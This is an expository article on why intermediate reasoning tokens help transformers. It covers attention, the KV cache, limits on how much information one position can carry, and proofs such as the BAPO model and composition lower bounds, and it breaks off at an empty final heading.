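# How intermediate reasoning tokens let transformers reread their input and work around fixed-size internal storage

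## How a transformer reads its input and where it stores results

A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Most are transformers, a neural-network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. Given a mathematical problem, a transformer can answer directly, or it can first write out its working in intermediate tokens, also called a chain of thought or a scratchpad. Writing out the working usually helps, though the reason is less settled. One explanation is that the model's storage is limited. It must produce a direct answer from a fixed-length list of numbers, so that list has to contain everything the answer depends on in usable form. Each intermediate token gives the model another pass over the question, so no single pass has to gather as much.

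In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to write out the steps of long addition in a "scratchpad". Above a certain size, their models learned to add this way, while models trained only on the answers failed at every size they tried. The models were small by present standards, so the scores are dated. The researchers expected the scratchpad to help partly because it lets a model compute for longer on a harder problem. The model can also put partial results in the text and attend back to them, which "removes the need to store all intermediate state in activations". According to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, a team at Google showed in 2022 that asking a model for step-by-step solutions let it solve problems that had seemed beyond it, and the technique spread under the name chain-of-thought prompting.

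### Tokens, hidden vectors and layers

A transformer works on tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words, word fragments, digits and symbols. Nye and colleagues used 29 + 57 as their example and put spaces between the digits so that each digit became one token. With an equals sign at the end, the problem is six tokens long: 2, 9, +, 5, 7, =.

The model looks up each token in a table and gets a list of numbers, which is the same every time that token occurs. It also uses information about the token's place in the sequence. From then on, the model holds one list of numbers, called the hidden vector, at each position. The model's designers choose the vector's length, which is 512 in the original transformer and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters.

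The vectors pass through a stack of layers, six in the original design and 32 in Llama-3-8B. In every layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own, with the same weights at every position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Here the final position is the equals sign, and if the model has computed correctly, the most probable next token is 8.

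The first token of the answer, 8, depends on all four digits of the problem. It is the tens digit, so it depends on the 2 and the 5, and on whether 9 and 7 add up to more than nine.

### Attention and the causal mask

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. At each position the layer derives three shorter vectors from the hidden vector: a query, a key and a value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a memory with searchable addresses. The query is a request, the keys are addresses, and the values are the contents at those addresses. The layer takes the dot product of the current query with every key it may use, turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. For position t,

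output(t) = Σ w(t, j) · value(j), with w(t, j) proportional to exp(query(t) · key(j) / √d),

where d is the length of a query. At the equals sign, a query that matches digits in the units place would put most of its weight on 9 and 7, and the average would carry something of both.

Llama-3-8B runs 32 such searches in parallel in each layer. Each one, called a head, returns 128 numbers, so a layer's attention returns 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers however long the text is. Averaging causes what Vaswani and colleagues described as "reduced effective resolution", and they added multiple heads to counteract it.

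Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The mask sets every later position's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The vector at the 9 therefore contains no information about 57. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) points out that whatever the early positions compute has to be useful for every possible continuation, because it can't depend on what comes next. After the 9, the text could add 57, divide by 3 or change the subject, and the vector at the 9 would be the same in each case. Only the positions of the 7 and the equals sign can attend to all four digits.

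### Generation and the cache

The model repeats the whole procedure for each new token, which is called autoregressive generation. In the notation of *Chain-of-thought* (Hsu, 2025), the input is x₁ to x_N. The model uses its output at position N to choose a token x_(N+1), appends that token to the input, and runs again. After T intermediate tokens, the answer comes from position N + T.

Suppose the model writes "units 6 carry 1 tens 8" before its answer, with every word and digit a single token, so that T is 6. At "units", the model has to retrieve the 9 and the 7 and output 6. At "carry", it has to retrieve them again, or retrieve what an earlier position computed from them, and output 1. At "tens", it needs the 2, the 5 and the 1 it has just written. When it answers, the 8 and the 6 are both in the text, so it only has to copy them.

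Because of the mask, adding a token at the end changes nothing at earlier positions. The model can therefore keep their keys and values in memory, and this store is the cache. Every new token adds entries to it in every layer, and attention at the new position runs over all of it. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head length × tokens × bytes per number.

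Llama-3-8B has 8 key-value heads, each shared by four query heads, and stores each number in two bytes. Its cache therefore takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. The six tokens of the addition problem take up about 0.79 megabytes, and the six tokens of working double that. The weights of Llama-3-70B occupy 140 gigabytes regardless of the text, and the cache for one text of 128,000 tokens adds another 42 gigabytes. Bytes per token differ by up to a factor of twelve among the models Singh compares, but in all of them the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

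The cache saves time but contains no information that the text lacks, because a model computes keys and values from hidden vectors using fixed weights and can always repeat that calculation. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, removed the cache from six models and recomputed everything at each step. When the most probable token was always chosen, each model generated the same 30 tokens as it had with the cache.

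Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) conclude in *State over Tokens* that the written text is the only thing that persists from one step to the next. They ask the reader to imagine working on a problem in a room with a whiteboard, where your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word before each reset. This is right about what information carries over but a little misleading about the work involved, because a model with a cache can attend to the keys and values it has already computed instead of redoing its earlier work at each step.

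### What stays fixed and what grows

Each hidden vector in a transformer has a fixed size, but the number of vectors grows, so its total memory grows too. Recurrent models instead read their input once, in order, into a memory of fixed size. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that attention removed this bottleneck by giving each step direct access to all previous hidden vectors.

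| | In Llama-3-8B | As the text gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 8 billion numbers | fixed |
| Layers | 32 | fixed |
| Precision | 16 bits per number | fixed |
| Hidden vector at one position in one layer | 4,096 numbers, 65,536 bits | fixed |
| Cache | 131,072 bytes per token | grows in proportion |

*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) objects to the idea that a chain of thought gives a transformer unbounded memory, because the model can't necessarily use everything it stores. It still computes each new token from the whole context in a constant number of sequential operations. If extracting the relevant state from a long text takes more steps than that, a perfect record of the text doesn't help. The objection doesn't apply to the addition problem, because the carry is written as a single token. It would have some force if the model wrote a long list of changes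 to a running total but never wrote the total itself.

### Why so narrow a channel is useful

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, so the vector can hold nearly 4,000 times as much information as the token. (*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gets a ratio of about 2,700 from a narrower vector and an estimate of 15 bits per token.) *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong et al., 2026) applies the same limit to N written tokens, which gives N times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and notes that real prose falls well below it because grammar and meaning make many of the words predictable.

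Writing a token to pass on a result is often less wasteful than it looks from these figures, because the next step often needs very little information. When adding 29 + 57, for example, the carry is a single bit.

Writing a result as a token also makes it available to every layer at later positions. Suppose layer 20 at the equals sign works out that there is a carry. That result is in the hidden vector that enters layer 21, so a later position can attend to it in layer 21 at the earliest, after most of that position's own layers have run. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) makes the stronger claim that hidden vectors travel up through the layers but never forward in time, and that only the generated token goes forward. Later positions do have access to earlier hidden vectors through their keys and values, but the information in a hidden vector can't reach layers below the one where it is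 read. If the model writes the carry as a 1, the 1 enters at the bottom of the stack. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) describes how partial sums and flags re-enter through the embedding layer, the lookup table at the start, which lets all 32 layers work with them.

The new token's position then adds its own 131,072 bytes to the cache. These entries contain what the 32 layers computed from the digit 1 and everything before it, for instance that the digit is a carry and belongs with the tens. The 17-bit limit therefore applies only to the information that returns to the first layer through the token, and later positions can still read the much larger store of information in the cache.

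Nye and colleagues gave another reason, which makes the narrowness an advantage. Small errors in a hidden vector can build up over many steps. A token is one entry from a list, so if the model's internal estimate of the carry is slightly off but 1 is still the most probable token, the next step receives an exact 1.

### The argument in premises

With this much in place, the storage argument looks like this.

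1. To produce the right token, the answer position has to gather everything in the input that the token depends on.
2. There is a limit to what one position can gather and hold in usable form, and the limit does not rise as the text gets longer.
3. Each intermediate token adds a position from which the model can attend to the input afresh.
4. What the new position searches for can depend on results already in the text.
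5. The model can therefore divide the work so that each position has to gather less than a direct answer would.

A position can also gather information indirectly. If the model has already worked out at the position of the 7 that the units add up to 16, the position of the equals sign needs to read only the carry, not both digits. The conclusion is about what a model can do, and training may or may not produce models that do it.

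Addition hardly shows this dependence on earlier results, because the model fetches the same digits whatever the carry is. But if the problem also requires finding the price of item number 29 + 57 in a long catalogue, an earlier computation must produce 86 before any query can pick out that item.

Even when a model answers directly, it attends to the input once in every layer, and a query in layer 25 can depend on what layer 10 retrieved. The model might well add the two numbers in its lower layers and fetch the price in its upper ones. Rereading means attending again from a newly generated position to the stored representations of the input, so it adds to the readings that a direct answer already makes. With L layers and T generated tokens, the model makes about L times T readings. For the addition problem, Llama-3-8B makes 32 readings before the first digit of a direct answer. With six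 tokens of working, it makes 224 readings across seven positions, from the equals sign to the written 8.

The count also shows why the storage argument is hard to test. Within one pass, a chain of dependent readings must end at layer 32, but a written token starts a new chain at layer 1. Each intermediate token therefore adds both another chance to read and more serial depth, which is the number of computations that can happen one after another. An experiment that only compares answers with and without intermediate tokens cannot show which of these made the difference.

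### How much one vector can hold

The premise that internal storage is limited looks the weakest, at least if the limit is on raw size. Four digits have 10,000 combinations, which take a little over 13 bits to distinguish, and a word problem of 100 tokens carries at most about 1,700 bits. Either fits into 65,536 bits of storage many times over.

The storage argument is about a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Only the activations can hold facts about the particular problem, such as that it contains a 9 and a 7. The model can store general facts, such as 9 + 7 = 16, in its weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every problem, so those facts don't have to be in the vector.

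Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text one vector can hold. They kept a model's weights fixed and adjusted a single input vector for each text until the model reproduced the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of English prose, and up to 792 tokens of random words, with at least 99% of the tokens correct. By their measure, the vector itself contributed a similar number of bits in both cases, about 4,900 for the books in their sample and 4,500 for random words, so the extra length of the prose came from the weights, which already predict a good deal of English. The measured capacity is around 7% of the theoretical ceiling, but still more than any ordinary word problem needs.

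An optimiser found the input vectors in this experiment by adjusting them over many steps, whereas a model answering a question has to fill the vector at its answer position itself, through attention, in one pass. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons for caution. It confirmed the raw capacity, with the same model exactly reproducing an average of 1,438 tokens. But such a vector steered the model into reciting its one text, and placing it in front of multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy, even with the original text still there to read. When the model had to generate its answers, it lost its abilities almost entirely.

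*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position, so that vector identifies the entire input. Billions of comparisons across six models found no exception. The proof assumes exact real numbers, however. With 16-bit numbers, there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible values of a 65,536-bit vector, so some prompts must share a vector. The result still stands for short prompts, where this limit is irrelevant. That seems to count against the premise that fixed-size storage is a constraint, but the result only concerns whether two vectors differ at all. They could differ in the last decimal place of one entry, and the next layer would have no practical way to compute a carry from that. The paper's method for recovering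 a prompt uses the vectors at every position, and how to do it efficiently from the last one alone remains an open question in the paper.

So if the premise is true, it must be true of usable information, which is how Schnabel and colleagues state it. They conjecture that models can accurately pass only a limited amount of information from earlier positions to the one that produces the next token. They call this amount the effective bandwidth, and it may be far smaller than the size of the vector suggests. They formalize the idea in a model where one can prove which problems exceed this bandwidth.

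### Rereading and restating

The scratchpad that Nye and colleagues wrote for 29 + 57 starts by repeating the problem as "2 9 + 5 7", with a carry of zero, before adding the units digits. This repetition is an example of restating, which means placing input tokens in the text a second time so that the model encodes them again while it can attend to the first copy.

When a model restates a token, the new copy can encode context that came after the original. A later position that attends back to the original 9 reads the key and value that the model computed before 57 appeared, and these never change. A second 9, further along, can attend to the 5 and the 7 of the first copy, so its hidden vector can represent "the units digit of the first number, to be added to 7". *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the formal model of limited bandwidth, an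 input that appears twice makes every problem solvable, and it has to restrict the formal model to close this "loophole".

Copying the input can also reduce accuracy. In *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to track the values of variables through simple programs. One version read the whole program, then wrote a scratchpad in which it copied every statement and inserted the current values. Another wrote the values between the statements as it read them, without copying. On programs longer than any in training, the copying version got 11.6% right, a version that answered directly got 24.4%, and the version that wrote notes between statements got 85.0%. Copying isn't the only difference between the two versions that wrote out values, since notes written between statements are also closer to the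 statements they concern. Still, having to reproduce 150 statements in order and put each value in the right place gives the model a second task it can fail.

Worked solutions often involve both rereading the problem and restating parts of it. To write a line such as "9 + 7 = 16", the model has to reread the problem to find the 9 and the 7, which the line then repeats.

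## Proofs that one answer step can carry too little information

Schnabel and colleagues defined the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), a simplified transformer in which only a set amount of information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. This made precise the premise that one position can gather only a limited amount of information in usable form, which was too vague to prove anything from. With the limit fixed, they could prove which problems can be solved within it.

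### The three functions

Take an input of n tokens and cut it after token k. The first k tokens are the prefix and the rest are the suffix. The answer position is at the end of the suffix, so whatever the answer needs from the prefix has to cross the cut. In a transformer, a suffix position can attend to an early token directly, or to something that the early positions have computed from several tokens. The BAPO has a separate limit for each route, and it consists of three functions:

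- The prefix oracle f takes the prefix and outputs a summary of a bits.
- The attention function g takes the suffix and a single prefix token with its position, and outputs 1 to select that token or 0 to leave it. At most b selected tokens cross the cut.
- The suffix oracle h takes the summary, the tokens that crossed, the suffix and k, and outputs the answer.

Write G for the set of tokens that cross. A BAPO solves a problem if

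h(f(x₁ … x_k), G, x_(k+1) … x_n, k) = the correct answer

for every input and every cut. When g selects more than b tokens, any b of them may cross, and h has to be right whichever they are. The functions can compute anything at all, with no limit on time or memory, so if every choice of functions fails, the only possible reason is that a and b are too small. Schnabel and colleagues call a problem BAPO-easy if some constant a and b work for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard if they have to grow with the input.

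Because of the causal mask, f computes its summary from the prefix alone, so the same summary must work for every possible suffix. Suppose the prefix is a string of 1,000 bits, the suffix is a number i, and the task is to output bit i. If i came first, the early positions could select that bit and pass it on. With i last and no attention, the summary needs at least 1,000 bits, because any shorter summary would be the same for two different strings, and i could be a position where they differ. Attention avoids this problem because g takes the suffix as input. It can select the token at position i, so one token is enough and no summary is needed.

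### Which problems need more as the input grows

The table gives the main results of Schnabel and colleagues. In the last column, o(·) means "growing more slowly than", and ε is any constant between 0 and 1. "Whole prefix" means that they found no better method than sending the entire prefix.

| Problem | Question | Enough | Proved not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index lookup | Which token is at position i? | 0 bits, 1 token | |
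| Equality | Are two bit strings the same? | 1 bit, 1 token | |
| Pair matching | Does some earlier number cancel the last one? | 0 bits, 1 token | |
| Regular language | Does a machine with q states accept the string? | log₂ q bits, rounded up, 0 tokens | |
| Majority | Are there more ones than zeros among n bits? | log₂ n bits, rounded up, 0 tokens | o(log n) bits with o(n^(1−ε)) tokens |
| Triplet matching | Do some two earlier numbers cancel the last one? | whole prefix | o(n/b) bits with b tokens, where b is o(n) |
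| Graph reachability | Does a path lead from s to t in a graph with m edges? | whole prefix | o(m^(1/c) log m) bits with o(m^(1−2/c)) tokens, for any whole number c ≥ 3 |

In the easy problems, either one token or a short running record is enough to determine the answer. Two strings are unequal if they differ anywhere, so g can select a token that differs from the corresponding token in the suffix. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that equality also needs the one-bit summary because, if the cut falls inside the second string, some of the pairs to compare lie wholly in the prefix, where only f can check them. For a regular language, f can run a finite automaton over the prefix and pass on the state it ends in. Parity, whether the number of ones is odd, needs only two states, so f passes on one bit.

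Matching pairs is easy and matching triplets is hard because g processes each prefix token separately. It can detect a 7 that cancels a final −7. But a 3 is useful only if the prefix also contains a 4, and g's output for the 3 can't reflect that. If b stays constant, the summary for triplets has to grow in proportion to n.

For reachability, suppose a graph consists of ten separate paths, each leading from one of ten start nodes to a different one of ten end nodes. The prefix contains the edges, and the suffix names one start node and one end node. The nodes can be paired in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and any two pairings give different answers for some start and end node. Without attention, f needs a different summary for each pairing, which takes 22 bits. Schnabel and colleagues suspect that their general bound for reachability is too low.

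### Majority by hand

Suppose the task is majority on 32 bits, the string is cut after the sixteenth bit, and attention is switched off, so b is 0. The answer is yes if the string has at least 17 ones. The prefix can have 0 to 16 ones, which makes 17 possible counts.

Each of these counts needs its own summary. Suppose two prefixes have 9 and 10 ones, and each is followed by a suffix with 7. The totals are 16 and 17, so the correct answers are no and yes. If f gave both prefixes the same summary, h would get identical inputs and would get one of the answers wrong. The same argument works for any two different counts. If the larger count is c, a suffix with 17 − c ones brings its total to 17 and leaves the smaller total at 16 or below. Since c is between 1 and 16, a 16-bit suffix can always contain that many ones.

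A 4-bit summary has only 16 possible values, so two of the 17 counts must share one. Four bits are therefore too few, whatever f and h compute. Five bits are enough because f can output the count. They are also enough at every other cut, since the longest possible prefix has 31 bits and therefore 32 possible counts, and five bits can represent 32 values.

The proof cuts the input in the middle because a lot of information has to cross there. If the cut comes just before the last bit, h needs only two bits, enough to indicate whether the first 31 bits contain at least 17 ones, exactly 16, or fewer. So the answer position may have very little left to gather, provided that earlier positions have kept count. The BAPO bound applies to the most demanding cut, which needn't be the one next to the answer.

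An input of n bits cut in the middle has n/2 + 1 possible counts, so no constant number of bits works at every length. The requirement grows very slowly, though. For a million bits, the summary needs 19 bits at the middle cut, and 20 bits are enough at any cut. The term "BAPO-hard" covers both this problem and triplet matching, where the requirement grows in proportion to the input length.

### How the proof defeats attention

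With attention switched on, a token that crosses the cut might differ between two prefixes, so the counting argument no longer works as it stands. In the 32-bit example, 16 attended tokens would carry the whole prefix across. The full proof therefore uses longer inputs and puts masking tokens, which are the same in every prefix, at the positions g would select.

Small numbers show how this works. Suppose someone proposes a BAPO for majority with a 4-bit summary and one attended token. The construction by Schnabel and colleagues defeats it on 68 bits, cut into a prefix of 51 and a suffix of 17:

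1. Write down 17 suffixes, containing 1, 2, and so on up to 17 ones.
2. For each suffix, work out what g would select. If it would select a 0 at some free position, put a 0 there in every prefix. If it would select only ones, put a 1 at such a position instead. Each suffix uses up at most one position, so a reserve of 17 zeros and 17 ones is enough. Put what remains of the reserve anywhere.
3. This leaves 17 positions. Make 17 prefixes by filling these positions with 1, 2, and so on up to 17 ones.

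Whichever suffix follows, the token that crosses can now be a masking token, which is the same in all 17 prefixes, or no token crosses if g selects nothing. Either way, h can distinguish the prefixes only by the summary, which has 16 possible values, so two of the 17 prefixes share a value. Suppose they have u and v ones in the last 17 positions, with u the larger. Each also has 17 ones among its masking tokens. A suffix with 18 − u ones brings the first input's total to 35, a majority of 68, and the second's to 34 or less. The BAPO gets the same information in both cases, but the correct answers differ.

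With b attended tokens, the proof needs about b times as many masking tokens, so the inputs get longer. The masking tokens still fit even if b grows almost as fast as n, say as n^0.99, and the summary still has to grow with log n.

The proof lets the least helpful of the selected tokens be the one that crosses, whereas real attention gives some tokens more weight than others. Schnabel and colleagues therefore also considered a version in which g scores each token and the highest-scoring tokens take priority, and another in which several attention functions run in sequence, each using what the previous one fetched. Majority, triplet matching and reachability remain hard for any constant number of such rounds. The proof is the same except that it needs more masking tokens.

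### A single layer and two linked facts

The BAPO has no heads or numerical precision, so its limits don't translate directly into the dimensions of a transformer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a bound in terms of those dimensions for a model with a single attention layer. The bound is for function composition. For example, a prompt lists the father of each of n people, then the birthday of each of n people, and the question is when Frédéric Chopin's father was born. To answer, the model has to find in the first list that the father is Nicolas Chopin, then find Nicolas's birthday in the second.

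Suppose the layer has H heads, each returning d numbers of p bits. If there are n possible birthdays, the layer can't answer all such questions when

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

The proof imagines three people who simulate the layer together. Faye has the list of birthdays, Grace has the list of fathers, and Xavier has the question. Attention returns a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another, and each sum splits into a part from Faye's tokens, a part from Grace's and a part from Xavier's. Faye can therefore compute her parts and send them to Xavier, which takes d + 1 numbers per head, or H(d + 1)p bits in total. Even if Faye knows that the question is about Frédéric, only Grace's list gives his father's name. Faye's message therefore has to work for any possible father, so in effect it has to contain the whole list of birthdays, which takes n log₂ n bits. If the message is shorter,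 two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't answer correctly for both when the father is someone whose birthday differs between them.

A single layer computes its queries once, before the father's name is available to search with. The causal mask isn't the obstacle, because the order of the text doesn't matter here. The storage argument applies to cases like this, where the right search depends on an earlier result. If the model first writes "Nicolas Chopin", it can search the birthdays for that name at the next position. Peng and colleagues expect a short chain of thought like this to get around their bound.

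For one layer of Llama-3-8B, H(d + 1)p is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. The bound applies once the lists have more than about 5,300 entries, and it guarantees only that the layer will sometimes be wrong. If R is the shortfall, n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p, then the layer's error rate over random lists and questions is at least R/(3n log₂ n). This minimum is 17% for 10,000 entries and stays below a third for lists of any length.

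Peng and colleagues point out that their proof makes almost no use of the list of fathers. The same reasoning applies to a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", as long as the answer has to come from the last token. The last token isn't "Einstein", and in a single layer its query can't depend on the name. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) has a similar result for finding where the only edge out of a given node leads. In a graph with M edges, a one-layer model needs H × d × p to grow in proportion to M. In the BAPO, a lookup takes one attended token because g can compare a prefix token with the entire suffix at once, whereas a real transformer needs an extra layer to bring the relevant pieces together. Schnabel and colleagues cite a proof that two layers are enough for index lookup. A one-layer bound therefore partly reflects limits that any real model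 overcomes by its second layer.

Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proved that one layer is limited at function composition even with exact real numbers, so rounding does not explain the limit. The proof needs a different technique because counting bits does not work at infinite precision.

### Longer chains and intermediate steps

Peng and colleagues also asked how many intermediate tokens a one-layer model needs to apply the same function many times, as in finding someone's father's father's father. They proved that for a long enough chain, the number of tokens grows at least as fast as √(n/Hdp). The bound applies only when n is very large, because the proof uses a chain whose length is a hundredth of that square root. With the dimensions of a Llama-3-8B layer, n would have to exceed 650 million for the chain to have even one link.

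Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, got an exact step count by using hard attention, where a head attends only to the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over positions. Their one-layer model needs exactly ℓ intermediate steps to apply a chain of ℓ functions. This closely fits the picture of one lookup per written token, but deployed language models have many layers and don't use hard attention.

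### More than one layer

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first proof for several layers that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Their task is a chain of L functions in which every step after the first needs the previous result and a new piece of the question:

i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), and so on up to i_L = f_L(w_L, i_(L−1)).

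The prompt lists the functions in reverse, so that the function needed last comes first, and it gives the question w at the very end. A transformer with L layers and a causal mask can't solve this for prompts of n tokens if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

A model with one more layer can do the task with H × d × p growing only like a power of log n. The same is true of a single-layer model that writes L intermediate tokens.

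The order of the prompt makes the task hard. The positions that hold f_L come early, so the mask prevents them from using any result that depends on later functions. The positions in between can't combine two functions in advance, because each step needs a piece of the question that appears only at the end. Chen and colleagues model this as a game in which each player holds one part of the prompt and each round represents one layer. In each round, players with later parts query players with earlier parts and receive short messages, but the players with earlier parts keep nothing from the exchange. The proof proceeds round by round, showing that a large set of possible functions would still have produced the same messages. After L rounds, several candidates for f_L remain, and they give different answers.

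Without the mask, about log L layers are enough. According to Kozachinskiy, proving limits on transformers with a constant number of layers generally seems to require a breakthrough in the theory of circuits, but the mask let Chen and colleagues prove theirs without one. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) has since extended their method to models that mix full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. Even a very large number of linear layers doesn't make up for a missing layer of full attention on this kind of task.

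The bound is extremely weak for actual models. For two layers as wide as those of Llama-3-8B, H × d × p is 65,536, or 2¹⁶, and the exponent is 1/256. The theorem would therefore rule nothing out until the prompt was at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens long, a number with 1,234 digits. It does establish that, for some tasks, an intermediate token can provide something that no fixed number of layers can provide at every chain length.

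Simpler chains need far fewer layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this k times. A transformer with a causal mask can do this in log₂ k + 2 layers (rounding the logarithm down), because each layer can double the length of the jumps already worked out. Small transformers trained on the task learned to do the same, and with six layers they managed 16 repetitions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes Chen and colleagues' task as a more complicated kind of composition because its functions take two arguments. A lookup chain in an ordinary word problem might resemble either task, so the number of links alone doesn't show that a model can't answer directly.

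### From the theorems to trained models

| | Schnabel and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | a constant number of attention rounds | one | any constant number L |
| Computation within a position | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| Limited quantity | a bits and b tokens across a cut | H(d + 1)p | Hdp |
| Where it fails | worst cut, input and choice of tokens | a share of random questions | worst input |
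| Needs the causal mask | yes | no | yes |
| Applies to Llama-3-8B's dimensions | only if a and b are small | one layer, over 5,300 entries | two layers, 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens |

Allowing unlimited computation strengthens the impossibility results, since a real network computes less and so can't do better. But it weakens the positive results, because calling a problem BAPO-easy means only that enough information could get across. A trained model may still fail to compute the answer from that information.

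The BAPO is the only one of the three that could explain failures at ordinary lengths, and only if a and b are small in real models. Schnabel and colleagues conjecture that they are small constants, but no theorem proves it. In the 32-bit example, Llama-3-8B would have 16 suffix positions, each receiving 65,536 bits from attention in each of 32 layers, so about 34 million bits could cross the cut when the problem requires only five. A single head that spreads its weight evenly over the string would return the proportion of ones, which is enough to decide majority. Schnabel and colleagues themselves note that, under the usual analysis of transformers as circuits, majority should be trivial for them.

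The evidence for the conjecture is mainly empirical. At lengths up to 200, deployed models answering directly did well on most of the easy problems and badly on the hard ones. But when a 200-bit input is cut in the middle, the first half has only 101 possible counts of ones, which fit into 7 bits. If models fail at majority because their summary of the input is too narrow, that summary must hold less than 7 bits. This would be a strange limit for networks of this size, given that Kuratov and colleagues stored about 4,900 bits in a single vector. Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know what causes the limit, and they suggest that it might even help models generalise.

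Models might instead fail at majority because a solution is hard to learn. Parity needs only one bit in the BAPO, and a transformer can represent it, but Schnabel and colleagues cite work showing that training has trouble finding a solution that also works on longer inputs. The same could be true of counting. A model that never learned to keep a reliable running count would fail at majority however much information could cross the cut.

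## What intermediate tokens can compute, and how many are needed

A BAPO answers in one step. To model a system that writes before it answers, Schnabel and colleagues apply the same BAPO repeatedly, appending each token it outputs to its input. The BAPO stops when it outputs a halting token, and the token just before that is its answer. The limits a and b apply at every step, and the cut can now also fall among the tokens already written. Each step only requires enough information to compute the next token, which can be far less than solving the whole problem in one step requires.

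### Following pointers through a table

In pointer chasing, the input is a table of n numbers, each between 1 and n, and the number at each position gives the next position to visit. The task is to start at position 1, make κ hops, and output the last number found. Take this table, with n = 8:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

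To follow four hops, a model can write down each number as it finds it. The last column shows what information must pass from position 4 and earlier to later positions.

| Step | Last token written | Position the model reads | Token it writes | Crosses the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 3 | the 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | the 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | nothing |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | nothing |

The answer is 4. At each step the attention function has to select one entry, and the last written token gives that entry's position. Every cut leaves at least the last token of the text in the suffix, so the attention function always has the position it needs. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that κ written tokens are enough for κ hops, with one attended token per step and no summary. The length of the table makes no difference, so 20 hops through a million entries take 20 tokens.

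Answering directly is much harder when there are many hops. In the tables that Tomlinson and colleagues use for their proof, position 1 points to the last entry, which gives the real starting point. The summary passed on from the early positions therefore has to work for every possible start, and its size must grow like (n/κ) log n. The proof allows ℓ rounds of attention that each fetch b tokens, and it covers chains of at least 2ℓb + 3 hops in a long enough table. With 32 rounds and one token per round, this is 67 hops or more.

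A transformer can easily follow four hops without writing intermediate tokens, because four successive rounds of attention can each follow one. Pointer chasing therefore can't distinguish limited bandwidth from limited serial depth.

### Text as the tape of a Turing machine

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a head that reads one cell of a tape at a time. At each step, fixed rules use that cell and the machine's current state to determine what it writes there, which of its finitely many states it enters next, and whether the head moves left or right. Given enough time and tape, it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. Schnabel and colleagues proved that a BAPO with a 2-bit summary and three attended tokens can simulate any Turing machine if it can write intermediate tokens.

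A model can't erase text, so the simulation writes a new copy of the whole tape at every step. It puts the machine's state just before the cell under the head. Suppose the tape is 1 0 1, the head is over the middle cell and the machine is in state A. The copy is "1 A 0 1". If the rule for reading 0 in state A is to write 1, move right and enter state B, the next copy is "1 1 B 1".

To write each symbol of the new copy, the BAPO attends to three tokens in the previous copy: the symbol at the same place, the symbol before it, and the state, whose position shows where the head is. If the symbol under the head lies before the cut, the 2-bit summary supplies it. This is enough to apply the rule near the head, and everywhere else the BAPO copies the old symbol. Each token therefore depends on only a few earlier ones, however complicated the whole computation is.

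Because of the copying, simulating a machine for 1,000 steps on 1,000 cells takes about a million tokens, nearly all of them unchanged from the previous copy. Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tokens may be impractically large. Tomlinson and colleagues extended the simulation to machines with several heads and tapes, which need fewer steps. For majority on n bits, simulating a one-head machine takes about n³ tokens. A two-head machine can pair off zeros and ones, which reduces this to about n².

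### Text as a log of memory writes

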